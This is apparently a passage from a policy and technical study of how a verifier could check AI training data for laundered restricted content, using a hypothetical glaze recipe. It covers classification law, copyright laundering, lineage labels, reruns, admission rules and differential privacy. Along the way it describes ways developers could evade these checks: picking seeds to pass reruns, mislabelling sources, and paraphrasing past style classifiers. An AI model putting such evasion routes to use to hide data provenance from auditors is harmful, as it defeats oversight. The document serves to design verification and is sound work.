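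People also write from memory, without a marked source. For these cases, agencies prepare classification guides, which list the elements of information about a subject and give each a classification level and duration. A guide to Harbour Blue might classify the feldspar and silica figures and leave the firing temperature unclassified. An employee who wrote "46 parts" from memory would then know to mark it. Such a guide is close to what the pottery firms need for a content screen, because it defines each element of the forbidden knowledge independently of any particular text.

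The order was written for people and applies awkwardly to language models. Its phrase "generating in new form" seems to describe a model's summary of a secret report. The order defines a document as recorded information in any medium, so a model's weights might count as one. But a derivative classifier has to be an identifiable person who followed the original classification decision, and someone who asks a model for a hundred lessons may not know which of them draw on a secret.

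### Counting the restatements

The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees this system and used to publish the number of classification decisions. Following the National Archives' *Standard Form 311* (2016), agencies counted new classified texts in every medium, including email, but not copies.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative decisions per original decision |
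|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 127,072 | 92,064,862 | about 725 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 | about 1,407 |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49 million | about 838 |

The 2011 figures come from the office's *Report to the President*, and Price (2017), in *National Archives*, reproduces the official release for 2016. The 2017 figures appear in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026. The last column is only a rough guide, because people also restate secrets from earlier years.

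The totals are less exact than they look. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) described them as estimates and noted that the State Department's inspector general had found shortcomings in how the department counted. The 2011 total was 20% higher than the year before, which the official report attributes to new rules for counting electronic material. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the office has published no government-wide count since 2017 because agencies' data was poor and inconsistent.

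A developer who rewrote a billion web pages once, and labelled each result by the same method, would need roughly 20 times as many decisions as the whole US government reported in 2017, too many for people to make one text at a time.

### How often the markings are wrong

The best recent figures on errors come from the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most frequent fault was a missing source list in documents that cited "multiple sources". This matters to a verifier because the source list records the document's lineage. Other documents had the wrong duration of secrecy, or wrong entries for who had classified them or what they derived from.

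The guides were also weak. Eight of the nine that inspectors examined failed at least one requirement, and three of them gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. At another agency, none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew the guide existed.

The five agencies are not a random sample of the government, and most of these mistakes are probably clerical. A more serious limitation is that inspectors reviewed documents that somebody had already treated as classified. If an employee paraphrases a secret in an unmarked memo, it looks like any other memo and never enters the sample. The error rate for marked documents therefore doesn't measure how often people launder information this way.

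Private companies that hold secrets under government contracts provide some evidence on escaped information. The trade publication ExecutiveGov, citing a congressional watchdog, reports that inspectors documented 815 violations in more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025. Nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information turned up on an unclassified system, and that figure includes only the spills that somebody noticed.

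People also mark too much information as secret. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still lists overclassification and a lack of standardization among its main concerns. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes a case in which the State Department approved a document for release but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) insisted that it stay secret. Two agencies of one government can disagree like this, so two pottery firms with opposed interests should expect frequent disputes over what their agreement covers.

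### Compilations

A person who follows all markings can still reveal a secret by combining unmarked items. To address this, the White House order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not reveal.

The two pages about Grey Heron fit this rule because only a reader with both can work out Harbour Blue's feldspar. An official could classify a memo that combined them and leave each page unclassified. The official then wouldn't have to choose which harmless page to suppress, at least while the pages stay in separate places.

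A training log that contains both pages is a compilation, even though nobody who assembled its billion documents was thinking about glazes. The rule lets an official restrict a combination once somebody has noticed it, but it provides no way to search for one, so it depends on a knowledgeable person recognizing what the items reveal together.

### Information that is secret from the start

The executive order leaves "Restricted Data" to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act uses that term for information about designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons, producing the special materials they need, and using those materials to generate energy. It excludes information that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

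Under the executive order, information becomes secret when an official decides that it should be. Restricted Data falls under the Act as soon as it exists, without any such decision, so lawyers sometimes call it "born secret". On its face, the Act could therefore apply to a scientist who had never seen a classified document. It is still disputed how far the government could enforce it against private people who worked only from public sources.

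This is the strongest kind of rule against laundering, because it applies regardless of a text's history. Suppose the pottery firms agreed that the proportions of Harbour Blue were controlled from the moment anyone wrote them down. The second firm would not have to show that a lesson came from the forum page. The rule would also cover a recipe that a model regenerated or inferred from scattered hints.

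The rule also applies to innocent people. A potter who arrived at the same glaze through her own experiments would have produced controlled knowledge without knowing that it was controlled. Removing the question of origin makes a violation easier to prove after a screen has found it. It doesn't make violations easier to find, because someone still has to recognize the recipe in the text.

### Models as derivatives of research data

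The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) releases some human genomic data only to researchers whose projects it has approved. In 2025 it told them not to share generative AI models trained on this data outside the approved group, or keep the models after the project ended, because such models can leak their training data. In practice, this treats the model much like a derivative of the data.

Such a rule restricts any model trained on the data, so an auditor doesn't have to extract anyone's genome from the weights, which would only sometimes succeed. The rule is deliberately broad and covers even models that memorized none of the data.

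It is workable because researchers accept the conditions before they receive the data, so NIH knows who they are and can refuse them data in future. Anyone can read the forum page with the Harbour Blue recipe without accepting any conditions.

### Public summaries of training data

The European Union's AI Act relies on disclosure. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*). Under the Act's preamble, providers should list their main data sources and may do so in narrative form. The European Commission's template for these summaries has a part for synthetic data, with questions about the models that generated it.

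The question about generating models is useful to a verifier. If the first pottery firm named the third company's model in its summary, the second firm would at least know whom to ask next. But a list of main sources would be very unlikely to include one forum page, and the third company might write in its own summary only that it had crawled the web. Mukherjee and Chang make a similar complaint on behalf of authors. They consider a narrative summary an important input to a legal test, but object that the author must still trace how a particular work passed from one model to the next.

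### The charge of copyright laundering

To win a copyright case in the United States, an author normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the new work is substantially similar to the protected parts of the old one. Courts can check the similarity by comparing the two works. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a Delaware court could still trace editorial summaries from the legal database Westlaw into a competitor's AI system. In 2025 it rejected the competitor's defence of fair use, the US rule that excuses some unlicensed copying.

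Mukherjee and Chang argue that this comparison fails when models train on one another's outputs. Suppose a developer trains a model on a collection of novels, generates text with it, filters out anything recognizable and trains a second model on the rest, then does the same to train a third. By then the text may not resemble any one novel closely enough for a court to find infringement, and a novelist would struggle to prove that the first dataset included her book. Mukherjee and Chang call this copyright laundering, and they call the chain of models an "AI Ouroboros", after the mythical snake that eats its own tail.

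They also consider whether existing law could cope. Courts could insist on a striking similarity, but laundered text would rarely show one. Courts could instead accept a similar overall feel, but with a training set as large as the internet, this would punish coincidental resemblance. Liability for helping somebody else infringe requires an identifiable infringement by that person. Judges can penalize parties for destroying evidence they had a duty to keep, but a developer has destroyed nothing if the pipeline never creates the evidence or the training log starts after the rewriting.

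### Facts are free to restate

Copyright protects an author's wording but does not protect the underlying facts, ideas or processes. The potter who posted Harbour Blue may have rights in her description of its colour, but not in the fact that it contains 46 parts of feldspar. Anyone may publish the proportions in their own words.

This makes copyright a poor model for the pottery firms' agreement. A good paraphrase discards the potter's phrasing, which copyright protects, but keeps all 16 bits of the recipe, which copyright leaves free and the agreement forbids. Textbooks, encyclopedias and newspapers depend on the freedom to restate information, so if an author accuses a developer of laundering, the developer may answer that its model learned only what anyone was entitled to learn.

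Rewording a work doesn't always avoid copyright infringement. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing*, a US appeals court found that a trivia book about the television comedy *Seinfeld* infringed copyright. The book took dialogue, characters and plot details that the show's writers had invented. In software cases, many US courts filter out ideas and standard elements, then compare what is left. An AI system's rewrite of a program could therefore infringe if it kept enough of the original's protected structure, even if no line of code were the same.

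### A presumption against derived models

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look at a model's lineage instead of the similarity of its outputs. They borrow from the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule in American criminal procedure, which bars prosecutors from using evidence derived from an illegal search. Mukherjee (2025) set out an earlier version of the proposal in *The AI Ouroboros and Copyright Laundering*.

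The proposal applies only after a court has ruled that training an earlier model infringed copyright, either because the developer obtained the works unlawfully or because fair use did not excuse the training. The court would then presume that any later model "principally derived" from the earlier model's outputs or distilled weights is tainted. "Principally" could refer to quantity, such as a large share of the training data, or to importance, such as a core ability acquired from the earlier model. The later model's developer could rebut the presumption by proving an independent and lawful lineage, or by curing the taint through a rebuild or verifiable unlearning. Otherwise the copyright owner could act against commercial use of the model without showing that any output resembled the original work.

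The main argument for this is that the developer knows where its data came from and the author has almost no way to find out, so the developer should have to produce the proof. A developer that kept no records would lose under this rule, while under current law the missing records can help it.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict rule of this sort in intellectual property could penalize valuable products that do not themselves infringe. He suggested weighing the infringer's state of mind, the chance of detecting the infringement and how much the later product itself contributed. Mukherjee and Chang reply that intent is hard to assign when automated pipelines pass data along, and that laundering is designed to make detection unlikely. They rely on proportionate remedies and the developer's right to rebut the presumption to limit the harm to innovation.

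A harder objection is that the presumption would restrict a later model even if it had kept only facts, which anyone may restate. The proposal's defenders can reply that it penalizes the original unlawful copying and leaves anyone free to learn the facts from a lawful source. The main dispute is whether this is fair to a developer several model generations later, who may have copied nothing. This is still an academic proposal, which no court has to follow.

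The proposed standard would also miss many cases involving a single recipe. If the first pottery firm added a hundred lessons from the third company's model to a billion other documents, its own model would hardly be "principally derived" from that source, yet it could still recite Harbour Blue. And if the third company had trained lawfully on the forum page, the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine would not apply, even though the company's model contained the whole recipe.

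### What a verifier between rival states would have

Classification depends on people whom one government trains and can punish. The White House order requires people who restate secrets to take a course at least every two years, and its penalties range from a reprimand to removal. But the Information Security Oversight Office found only one agency that was proactively cutting off access for people who missed their training. A verifier from a rival state can't train or dismiss the other side's engineers, and an engineer who launders data may be following orders.

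One country's classification markings apply in another only by consent. Under the US order, secrets that a foreign government supplies in confidence keep their original markings or receive a US level that protects them at least as well. This works for allies who choose to share, but it doesn't cover a recipe that both sides found on the web, or one that a state wants its own models to learn.

Copyright depends on judges who can order a company to hand over its records. Two states could create a tribunal by treaty, but it would have only the powers both granted, and either could stop cooperating when a case went badly. The NIH approach needs one party to control the only supply of the data. A state might have that control over its own secrets, but not over public knowledge.

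Secrecy law can hinder a verifier. If a training set contains a state's classified documents, foreign inspectors have no automatic right to read them, so the state can offer hashes and withhold the text. The hashes would establish custody of the documents, but inspectors could not screen the content unless the two sides agreed on a secure facility or a machine that both trusted to read the files.

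Two features of these laws could still go into a treaty. The states could write a joint classification guide listing each forbidden element, though each state might hesitate to show a rival exactly which details it considers dangerous. They could also reverse the burden of proof, as the copyright proposal does, and agree that data without an acceptable lineage stays out of training until the developer accounts for it. No court would have to find a violation first. The developer would still write the lineage record, so the verifier would need a way to check it against what had happened to the data.

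## Recording and limiting transformations before the log begins

A verifier can check what happened to a text before ingestion only with evidence from that earlier stage. The developer can record each transformation, and the verifier can repeat some of them. The agreement can also restrict which texts may enter training, or require transformations that provably lose information.

### Lineage records and inherited labels

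A lineage record is a graph in which each node is a text, dataset or model, and each link names the transformation that made one node from another. The developer labels the original sources "open" or "restricted". Software then labels everything derived from them by Denning's rule, under which a result is restricted if any of its inputs is restricted.

Suppose the first pottery firm's pipeline takes Harbour Blue through four steps:

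| Step | Label if the record starts at the forum page | Label if the record starts at the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software strips menus and advertisements from the forum page | Restricted | No entry |
| 2. A model rewrites the cleaned page as a lesson | Restricted | Open |
| 3. Another model translates the lesson into German | Restricted | Open |
| 4. An editor adds the translation to 10,000 harmless texts | Whole collection restricted | Whole collection open |

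In the last column, somebody entered the lesson as original writing, so the lesson and everything made from it got a clean label. The later entries are all accurate, but they don't correct the first one. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, explain why better analysis of the record wouldn't help. They describe two histories that leave the same record. In one, a source produced the training text. In the other, a different source produced an identical text, and somebody later attached the first source's name to it. A program that reads only the record can't tell the two histories apart, because it gets the same input both times.

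The middle column has the opposite problem, because one lesson has restricted 10,000 harmless texts. The developer could label each text separately, but once a model trains on the collection, strict inheritance restricts everything that model writes. Computer scientists call this label creep, which *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) describes as labels rising until a computation can no longer do anything useful.

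Label creep can happen quickly. If a share p of the original sources is restricted, and a derived text draws on m of them independently, the chance that it inherits the restriction is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Suppose one source in a thousand is restricted and each step combines ten texts from the step before. The share of texts derived from at least one restricted source is 1% after one step, 10% after two, 63% after three and over 99.9% after four.

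Licences on public datasets already show this pattern, although they restrict how people may use data, not what it may contain. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, audited nearly 4,000 datasets. By volume, 21% of the text carried a restrictive licence on the dataset itself, but 99.8% carried a restriction from at least one of its sources, often because a model from OpenAI or another company with a non-compete clause had written some of the text. A label that covers 99.8% of the data would barely help a verifier decide what to read.

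Researchers have looked for less sweeping rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through language models an open problem and proposes fuzzy labels, which would estimate how much information an output carries about each labelled input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages in a prompt influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so that the new answer needs only their labels. This method covers only the prompt, so it would miss a recipe the model had learned in training. Fuzzy labels would also need to be very precise, because 16 bits could be enough to carry all of Harbour Blue.

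In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of AI agents with different layouts, sizes and members. Label creep reduced the usefulness of some designs less than others, but design alone could not prevent the loss, so they conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels. For the pottery firms, that would mean a reviewer or content screen that reads each restricted text and marks it open if it finds no recipe, but any text with an overlooked recipe would be marked open too.

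### What lineage studies have found

The best evidence on real lineages comes from post-training datasets, which developers often build from one another. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to trace the sources of 83 influential datasets, and the sources of those sources, from documentation, papers and blog posts. People checked the uncertain links. The search found 430 datasets joined by 971 links.

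One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. Its makers had not added the benchmark directly, but they had used two other datasets that included it. In all, the researchers found leaked questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. *OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier project from the same laboratory, traced one mathematics dataset back through 11 generations. A developer who checked only the immediate sources of such a dataset would miss most of its history.

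Lineage has an advantage over content screening because, as Li, Shang and colleagues point out, a link between two datasets remains valid however heavily somebody rewrites the text. If the second pottery firm finds the forum page in an old dataset, it can list every recorded descendant, including the German ones, without recognizing the recipe in any of them. However, the method can't recover a source that a dataset's makers forgot or concealed.

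Missing entries are common even where nobody seems to be hiding anything. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed licences along 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Among chains whose dataset had no licence, the model trained on it had one in 88.8%. Permissive licences survived to the end of 95.1% of their chains, but each type of licence that imposes conditions on reuse survived in fewer than 7%.

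For example, more than 1,600 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a text-embedding model with a permissive licence. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, so the model's permissive licence depends partly on permissions that nobody is known to have given. This is the same failure as the lesson entered as original writing.

The chains came from popular models whose makers had declared their training data, and Jewitt and colleagues don't know whether other developers keep better or worse records. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), a much larger survey, found that half the models derived directly from Google's Gemma family had lost their licence information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that nobody can check large parts of the open ecosystem from end to end, because their origins can't be traced.

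### Repeating the declared transformations

A verifier can test some of the claims in a lineage record by re-execution, which means running a declared transformation again on its declared input. Suppose the first firm recorded that a certain model wrote a lesson from a museum's page on cobalt. The verifier gives the same model the same page and instructions. If the lesson actually came from the forum page, the new version should lack the Harbour Blue proportions, provided the model can't produce them without that page.

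Nobody could afford to repeat every transformation, so the verifier picks some at random after the developer has committed to the record. If a share f of the declarations is false, the chance of finding at least one in n independent samples is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False declarations | Chance with 100 samples | Chance with 1,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
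| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 24 in a billion | 0.0002% | 0.002% | about 125 million |

Sampling therefore works well against a developer who routinely makes false declarations, but it would almost certainly miss 24 lessons about one glaze in a log of a billion texts.

The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false declaration. If it does so only half the time, f is halved, and the chance that 100 samples catch a developer with 1% false declarations falls from 63% to 39%.

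Reruns are straightforward for ordinary software, which should produce the same file and therefore the same hash. Language models are harder to rerun exactly. They usually choose each word partly at random, so the verifier needs the same random seed. Always choosing the most likely word removes that randomness, but rounding errors remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the hardware or with how many requests the machine is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can switch the model's choice, which then changes the text that follows. If two runs diverged at one token in a thousand, a lesson of 700 tokens would match exactly only about half the time.

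The verifier could instead use a looser test, which gives the model the declared input and the logged lesson and checks whether it could plausibly have produced each word. This test tolerates rounding errors, but it can also let a false figure through. For example, a model making up a glaze might assign similar probabilities to 44 and 46 parts of feldspar. Mismatched quantities therefore deserve more attention than mismatched phrasing.

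The developer must not be free to choose the seed either. Otherwise they could run the program repeatedly, keep only a version with the right feldspar figure, and still pass the rerun. Computing the seed from the input's hash, much as Proof-of-Training-Data does for training, removes that choice.

Many existing records are too vague for any of this, because a verifier can't rerun a model without knowing which model it was. Chang and Zhu audited a collection of synthetic Japanese speech about patient handovers between carers. It had stable identifiers and fixed versions of its training sets, but the records named the generating models by labels that can refer to different versions over time, omitted which code had produced each clip, and gave no version for one of the checking prompts. Longpre and colleagues found that the most common generator of synthetic datasets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified",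 at 15.0%.

Even a perfect rerun shows only that the declared input and program were enough to produce the output, not where the input came from. If the model had learned Harbour Blue in its own training, it might add the proportions to a lesson based on the museum page, and the rerun would add them again.

### Admission rules

Admission rules apply to inputs and models before the developer uses them. Under these rules, developers may train only on text from origins that the agreement recognizes, whereas by default they may train on any text that nobody has objected to.

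One such origin could be a dated public snapshot, such as a web crawl that a third party published, with its hash, before the agreement. Both firms could download identical files, and a verifier could screen them once on behalf of all developers, before anyone rewrote them. As with a dated model, the snapshot's date rules out the recipe only if the snapshot was made before the potter first mixed Harbour Blue.

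Newer text could come from registered sources, such as publishers or archives that sign what they deliver and let the verifier inspect their records. The verifier would then know whom to question about a suspicious document, although a supplier could still collude with the developer.

The rule would also need to cover models that write training data. Before registering one, the verifier would examine its training data and test its behaviour. Each check can catch something the other misses, because the data review may overlook a page about glazes and the tests may fail to elicit a recipe the model has learned. Behavioural tests also matter because subliminal learning can pass on a tendency that no reader would notice in the text. Registration would apply to one version of the model, identified by the hash of its weights.

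The verifier then needs evidence that the registered model wrote the text. A signature from whoever runs the model would help, as would rerunning the model. The style of the text is weaker evidence. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven language models had written passages about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages and 96.7% after translation into another language and back. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after rewriting in a different style, while guessing would score about 14%. A similar classifier trained on examples of these rewriting methods scored over 99% on text rewritten in the same ways. When Armstrong left style rewriting out of its training, it scored 83.4% on text rewritten that way, and a method unlike any of these could lower accuracy further.

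Admission rules would exclude a lot of useful data. According to Jewitt and colleagues, only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, declare their training datasets. Requiring this before registration would exclude about 93% of the models before anyone had examined their data. *OpenDataArena* reports that post-training datasets made entirely from scratch are scarce, so a developer couldn't easily replace derived datasets with original ones. A fixed snapshot also excludes all later news, research and software until somebody publishes and screens a new snapshot.

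These costs reflect a market in which hardly anyone has had to keep such records. Suppliers would probably keep better records if they could not sell data without them, but older datasets whose makers have lost track of the sources would still be excluded.

### Transformations with a guarantee

An ordinary rewrite may keep all 16 bits of the recipe, but differential privacy can limit how much information passes through. It is a mathematical guarantee about randomized procedures, and hospitals or technology companies can use it to learn from personal data without revealing much about any one person.

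Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, such as one web page. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider values of ε below 10 reasonable and those below 1 strong.

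In training, developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the model's weights and adding random noise. They can then train other models on synthetic text written by the protected model. The guarantee carries over to anything they make from that text.

Suppose the Harbour Blue recipe appears in only one record, and the synthetic text is generated with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Changing the recipe in that record can make any result at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Someone who at first considered all 65,536 recipes equally likely could therefore raise the probability of the right one to at most 1 in 24,000, even with full access to the synthetic text. This gives real protection to a recipe that appears only once, whether or not anyone recognizes it.

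The protection weakens when the recipe appears in several records. Suppose k pages contain it, and change them one at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε, so after k changes the limit is

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

With ε = 1, a factor of F allows the right recipe a probability of at most F / (F + 65,535), which gives these limits:

| Pages with the recipe | Maximum factor | Highest probability the guarantee allows for the right recipe |
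|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 1 in 440 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 4 |
| 12 | 163,000 | About 7 in 10 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | Almost certain |

At 12 pages, the guarantee no longer keeps a reader's confidence in the right recipe below 50%, and at 50 pages it allows near certainty. If δ is above zero, it also grows with the number of pages. The guarantee weakens because differential privacy is designed to hide what is peculiar to one record while preserving what many records share, such as a widely copied recipe.

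*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee, with an ε of at most 2, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count separately, and some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. If a page appeared seven times and each copy fit in one sequence, the guarantee's factor could reach e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

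Even with a loose bound, the model may not learn the recipe, since experiments suggest that actual protection can be stronger than the bound guarantees. VaultGemma's developers prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. With stricter privacy budgets, the models did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested.

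However, the noise also makes permitted facts harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products newer than its original training data. They then had it write articles on those products and checked the claims. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. With an ε of 8, 31.6% were correct, no better than the 32.9% before fine-tuning. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a trivia test, against 39.8% for a comparable model trained without differential privacy. Its developers judged it to be about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

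The firms could restore the strong guarantee by treating every text that contains Harbour Blue as one record. But somebody would first have to find all those texts, which is what makes content screening difficult. Lineage helps with part of it. If the developer has rewritten the forum page 24 times and recorded the links, software can group the 24 versions. It can't group posts by potters who each described the glaze independently, because no recorded links connect them.

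The guarantee also covers only the data processed by the protected procedure. The VaultGemma developers warn that private fine-tuning leaves a model's original training data unprotected. A generating model pretrained on the forum page could still output the recipe, however much noise the developer added later.

### Documents written outside the system

None of these controls can stop an employee who reads the forum page at home, writes a lesson from memory and submits it as her own work. The lineage record would begin with her name, and there would be no program to rerun. An admission rule would have to reject all new writing by staff, or register her as a source and trust her. Differential privacy would limit what a model learned from one lesson, but would guarantee almost nothing if she submitted 50. The record would look the same if she used a language model on a private computer to write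 the lessons.

Better records can't cover what she does outside the monitored system, but many leaks don't involve anyone like her. Caco-1.3M contains benchmark questions carried over from the datasets it reused, and a crawler can pick up the forum page without anybody noticing. If the record starts at the crawler and a screen checks the page in its original wording, the developer can remove the page along with all the recorded text derived from it. The screen may still miss the page, but the developer can keep track of it after software rewrites it.

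The controls also make bulk transfer harder. A person who retyped one text a minute would need more than 130 years of full-time work to enter the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three laboratories of collecting. A machine could enter them quickly, but the developer would have to explain millions of texts with no registered source. A limit on unregistered text could therefore prevent the transfer of a broad skill or a whole field of knowledge, but not of a one-line recipe.

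Admission rules can narrow the search even for a single recipe. If the employee's 24 lessons are scattered among a billion texts of unknown origin, a reviewer reading at random has almost no chance of finding them. If the rules confine new human writing to a pool of 10,000 texts, a reviewer who spends a minute on each can read them all in about four weeks. The reviewer would still have to recognize the recipe, and the employee could pass off her lessons as the work of a registered source. But she would need that source's signature or a colleague willing to falsify an entry, whereas without the controls she would need only a rewriting program.

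A signed entry also remains as evidence. If the finished model reproduces Harbour Blue, investigators can look up who submitted texts about glazes and question them. The prospect of being questioned should deter an employee acting alone more than one whose employer asked for the lessons.
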